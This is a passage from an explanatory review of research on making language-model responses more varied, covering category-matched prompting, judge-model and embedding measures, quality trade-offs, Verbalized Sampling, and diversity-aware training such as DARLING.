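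In one example, the problem is to find x when 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the added instruction is that there is only one correct answer but more than one way to reach it, so the model should use a different method each time. One response rewrites 4ˣ as 2²ˣ, so 8 = 2x and x = 4. Another takes logarithms of both sides to get 8 ln 2 = 2x ln 2, which also gives x = 4. A pupil who didn't follow the first explanation can try the second.

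The instruction for a riddle is to vary creative elements such as tone, theme and structure. Two of the paper's sample riddles have the answers "footsteps" and "a map". Both riddles are old, so a response can be different without being original.

The user doesn't have to see every response the software generates. In one test prompt, a parent wanted a single baby name because lists made them anxious. The software could generate several names and show this parent only one, so that not every parent gets the same suggestion.

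### Whether people see the same differences

To test the definitions, the researchers had 22 annotators decide whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Half used their own judgment and half followed the definition for the pair's category. GPT-4o wrote all the responses. There were 15 pairs for each category except mathematics problems, which the researchers left out because several annotators couldn't follow them. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions mostly match what people already consider different.

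Three language models then judged the same pairs using the definitions. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the annotators who used their own judgment, compared with 0.78 for distance between embeddings and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary.

This comparison favours the judging models. They answered yes or no, as the annotators did, while embedding distance is a graded score, which can't correlate perfectly with yes-or-no verdicts. If a share p of the pairs differ, the highest rank correlation that a graded score can reach is about

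√(3p(1 − p))

The maximum for a graded score is 0.87 when half the pairs differ. On questions with one correct answer, the judging models scored 1.00 and embeddings only 0.43. But 0.43 is the maximum for a graded score if only one of the 15 pairs differs, so the embeddings may have ranked these pairs perfectly. On creative writing, embeddings (0.79) did better than two of the three judging models (0.67 and 0.74).

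The judging models still have a practical advantage over embeddings for counting distinct ideas. With embeddings, a researcher must choose the distance at which two responses are treated as different, and the right distance varies with the task.

### Gains in each category

The main test used 344 prompts and five models. For each prompt and method, the researchers drew five responses, and the judging models counted how many were distinct and scored quality from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4, first with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, then with the software repeatedly asking for another response. "Plain request" means the software asked only for a different response, and "matched request" means it specified the kind of difference.

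| Kind of task | Distinct: ordinary sampling | Distinct: plain request | Distinct: matched request | Quality: ordinary → matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 3.09 → 3.14 |
| Many correct answers | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.67 → 4.62 |
| Random choice | 2.14 | 4.93 | 5.00 | 4.23 → 4.52 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 | 4.33 → 3.94 |
| Problem with many solutions | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 | 4.76 → 4.22 |
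| Factual information | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 | 4.45 → 4.16 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 | 4.73 → 4.53 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 | 4.85 → 4.38 |

If a user wants another Spanish-speaking country, a plain request is enough. The matched request helped most with methods for solving a problem, perspectives on facts, and creative writing. On questions with one correct answer, a plain request for something different produced additional answers that had to be wrong, and the matched request prevented this.

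The gains for creative writing may be partly circular. The instruction asks the model to change the tone, genre or theme, and the judges count such changes as differences. A high score therefore shows that the model followed the instruction, but a reader might still find the five stories very similar. The annotators also agreed least often on creative writing (74% of the time, compared with 90% overall).

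The counts also come from one set of five responses per prompt, so they don't show how much variety there would be across users. Suppose the model produces the same five riddles in every conversation and the software shows each user one at random. Two users would then get the same riddle 20% of the time. That is much better than always getting the same one, but many users would still share each riddle. In a separate, encouraging test on 100 of the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, pooling the responses of three commercial models raised the number of distinct creative responses from about two to about 4.5.

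On contested questions, the method brings out views that users would otherwise miss. When asked whether cities should prioritize cars or public transport, all three commercial models gave answers favoring public transport by default. When GPT-4o was given the matched instruction, its output also included a case for cars in spread-out cities. Putting both views in a single response would be better than showing each user one of them, since advice shouldn't depend on chance.

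The added instruction causes a different problem on questions with one correct answer, because it tells the model to keep its answer the same. With the instruction, GPT-4o gave the same answer each time it was asked such a question, compared with an average of 2.1 different answers per question under ordinary sampling. On the 50 questions from a hard factual test, it was right 28% of the time with the instruction and 36% without it. That drop could be due to chance, but the agreement didn't make the model more accurate. A developer who uses agreement between samples to detect uncertainty needs to draw those samples without the instruction.

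### Whether variety costs quality

Many studies find that more varied responses are worse. Jain and colleagues argue that this trade-off may come from measuring both variety and quality without regard to the task. They scored quality once with a general reward model and once with a checklist written for each prompt.

The reward model scored the riddle about footsteps 0.07 and the one about a map 0.92, though both got full marks on the checklist. It also scored two correct solutions to the problem about the divisors of 196 at 1.07 and 0.34. With scores like these, a model that repeats the higher-scoring riddle appears better than one that alternates between two good riddles.

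Checklists can have the opposite problem. For each prompt, a judging model writes up to five yes-or-no questions and then scores responses against them. When the prompt asked for a four-line love poem, the questions were whether the response was a poem, was about love and had exactly four lines. A dull poem can pass all three, so the checklist can't show whether variety made the poems worse.

Even so, GPT-4o's checklist scores for quality fell when it wrote five matched responses at once, from an average of 4.55 to 4.02 across the seven categories where variety is welcome. The researchers call the trade-off negligible and point out that 4 means "good" and 5 "very good". But within that average, scores fell by a full point for factual information (4.41 to 3.39) and for problems with many solutions (4.66 to 3.66).

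Length may explain part of this, because five responses written together had to share a limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 200 each. When GPT-4o wrote them one at a time, average quality fell only to 4.30. The trade-off therefore looks smaller with better measurement, but on this evidence it doesn't disappear.

### When the model picks the wrong category

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same category as the researchers for 82% to 86% of prompts, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Mistral 7B. The researchers give this lower agreement as one reason why the small models lost more quality.

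Treating a request for gift ideas as creative writing does little harm, because the user still gets several ideas. But if the model treats a question about a historical date as having many correct answers, it is asked for several dates, and all but one will be false. With matched requests, Llama averaged 1.55 different answers to questions with one correct answer, compared with 1.45 under ordinary sampling, so the method failed to narrow its answers where it should have.

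Some prompts are also hard to classify. A request to rephrase a sentence, for example, looks open-ended even though the meaning must stay the same. Two of the researchers initially disagreed about 11 prompts. The researchers suggest that a model can fall back on its usual behaviour when a prompt fits no category. A developer could do the same for doubtful cases, since a model does less harm by repeating a riddle than by inventing a date.

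### Temperature and Verbalized Sampling

Raising the temperature widens answers whether or not the task calls for variety. When Jain and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 2, the average number of distinct responses rose from 1.57 to 2.38 for questions with one correct answer, but only from 1.08 to 1.24 for advice. Random choices also became more varied (1.86 to 3.14), as did creative writing (1.18 to 1.89), but methods for solving problems and perspectives on facts hardly changed. Top-p was 0.9 throughout, which probably limited the effect.

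Verbalized Sampling asks the model to list several responses with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a request for five jokes about coffee, where the first has a stated probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25. If the other three had 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the effective number of jokes would be about 4.5. The handbook attributes mode collapse to "typicality bias", human raters' preference for familiar text, which training amplifies.

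Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for many answers and found that Verbalized Sampling performed about as well or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the simple request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the simple request and 93.8% with probabilities. This test measured how many answers a model can list, so Verbalized Sampling might still help with jokes or stories.

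### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can also train a model to give varied answers without being asked. DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) generates several responses to a prompt and sets each one's reward by multiplying its quality score by its average distance from the others. Suppose a common joke has a quality score of 0.8 and a distance of 0.1, while a rarer one has a quality score of 0.6 and a distance of 0.5. The reward is 0.08 for the common joke and 0.30 for the rarer one, so training favours the rarer joke even though it is slightly worse.

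DARLING originally measured distance the same way for every task. Jain and colleagues replaced that measure with GPT-4o's judgments based on the eight categories, and reversed the multiplier for questions with one correct answer so that agreement between responses raised the reward. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on real users' prompts. The table gives the average number of distinct responses out of five at a temperature of 1.

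| Training | One correct answer | Problem with one solution | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.45 | 2.42 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| Reward for quality only | 4.00 | 3.09 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 2.65 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| DARLING with the eight categories | 3.89 | 3.47 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

Rewarding quality alone made creative writing and advice less varied. Both versions of DARLING reversed this, and the version with categories did much better. But all three kinds of training made the model far less consistent on questions with one correct answer, and reversing the multiplier barely helped. More than half the training prompts asked for creative writing, which may partly explain this, although the problem remained with a more balanced set of prompts. On that set, the original DARLING did worse than rewarding quality alone on both creative writing (2.16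 vs. 2.58) and advice (1.33 vs. 1.51).

These experiments were exploratory. GPT-4o provided the training signal for the version with categories and also judged the results, so the model may have learned to satisfy GPT-4o in particular. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the results can't show how to avoid the original loss of variety.

Diverse Preference Optimization changes the preference data instead of the reward. The preferred response in each pair is good but rare, and the rejected one is worse but common, so the model learns to give its usual answers less often. Jain and colleagues cite this method but didn't test it.

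Other researchers combine training and prompting by teaching a model to vary its answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to link different kinds of answer to special tokens, so software can choose a kind by adding its token. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the collection of contested prompts of the same name, also trains a model to vary its answers through a control that software can adjust. It reports that starting reinforcement learning from such a model preserves variety in mathematics and code, where standard imitation training caused it to collapse.

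### Should the fix be in the prompt or in the training?

A provider can change the prompt with little effort and without involving the user. Training takes more work, but it can widen a model's answers without extra instructions or several responses per request. Jiang and colleagues favoured training because min-p sampling had done little to increase variety, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even the human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in variety.

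Researchers tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. All five rewordings increased variety, as measured from embeddings. The poet prompt increased it most, and its responses were about a quarter shorter than usual, so the extra variety didn't come from longer answers.

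The rewordings mainly increased variety within each model. The average distance between different models' typical answers hardly changed, and for four of the five rewordings it fell slightly. Someone who used the poet prompt would get more varied metaphors from one model, but switching to another model would add only about as much variety as it did before.

Another language model then sorted samples of 100 responses by their main idea. With the poet prompt, the most common idea's share of the responses it could classify fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

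Rewording may still produce new ideas. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 responses shared it, so a metaphor that appeared once was left unclassified. The poet prompt raised the share of unclassified responses from 20% to about 45%. If each of those responses contained its own idea, the effective number of ideas would have risen from about 8 to about 24, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to a tripling. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested only metaphors and didn't check whether the new ones were good.

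By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues conclude in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that changes made when a model is used can't fix a loss of diversity in its trained weights. But switching off the Olmo models' written reasoning tested only one change of format. The main experiments didn't include prompts that ask for different answers, so they can't rule out the kind of gain that Schaeffer and colleagues found.

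Training may not be an easy fix either. The two full Olmo lines were trained on different data but ended with similarly low variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore suggest that broader data may slow the loss without changing how much variety is left at the end. They suggest developers may also need different training objectives, such as ones that penalize a model for leaving out valid answers, but they didn't test any.

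The two findings are compatible because the weights determine how a model answers every prompt, including one that asks for something unusual. A trained model can describe time as a river by default and still describe it as a thief when a user asks for a less common metaphor. But if training has made an answer so unlikely that no practical prompt will produce it, only further training or an outside source can restore it.

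Researchers could find out how much of the loss is of each kind by prompting every Olmo checkpoint for varied answers and seeing which of the base model's good answers reappear. Mathematics would be a convenient place to start because a program can check whether a rare answer that reappears is correct.
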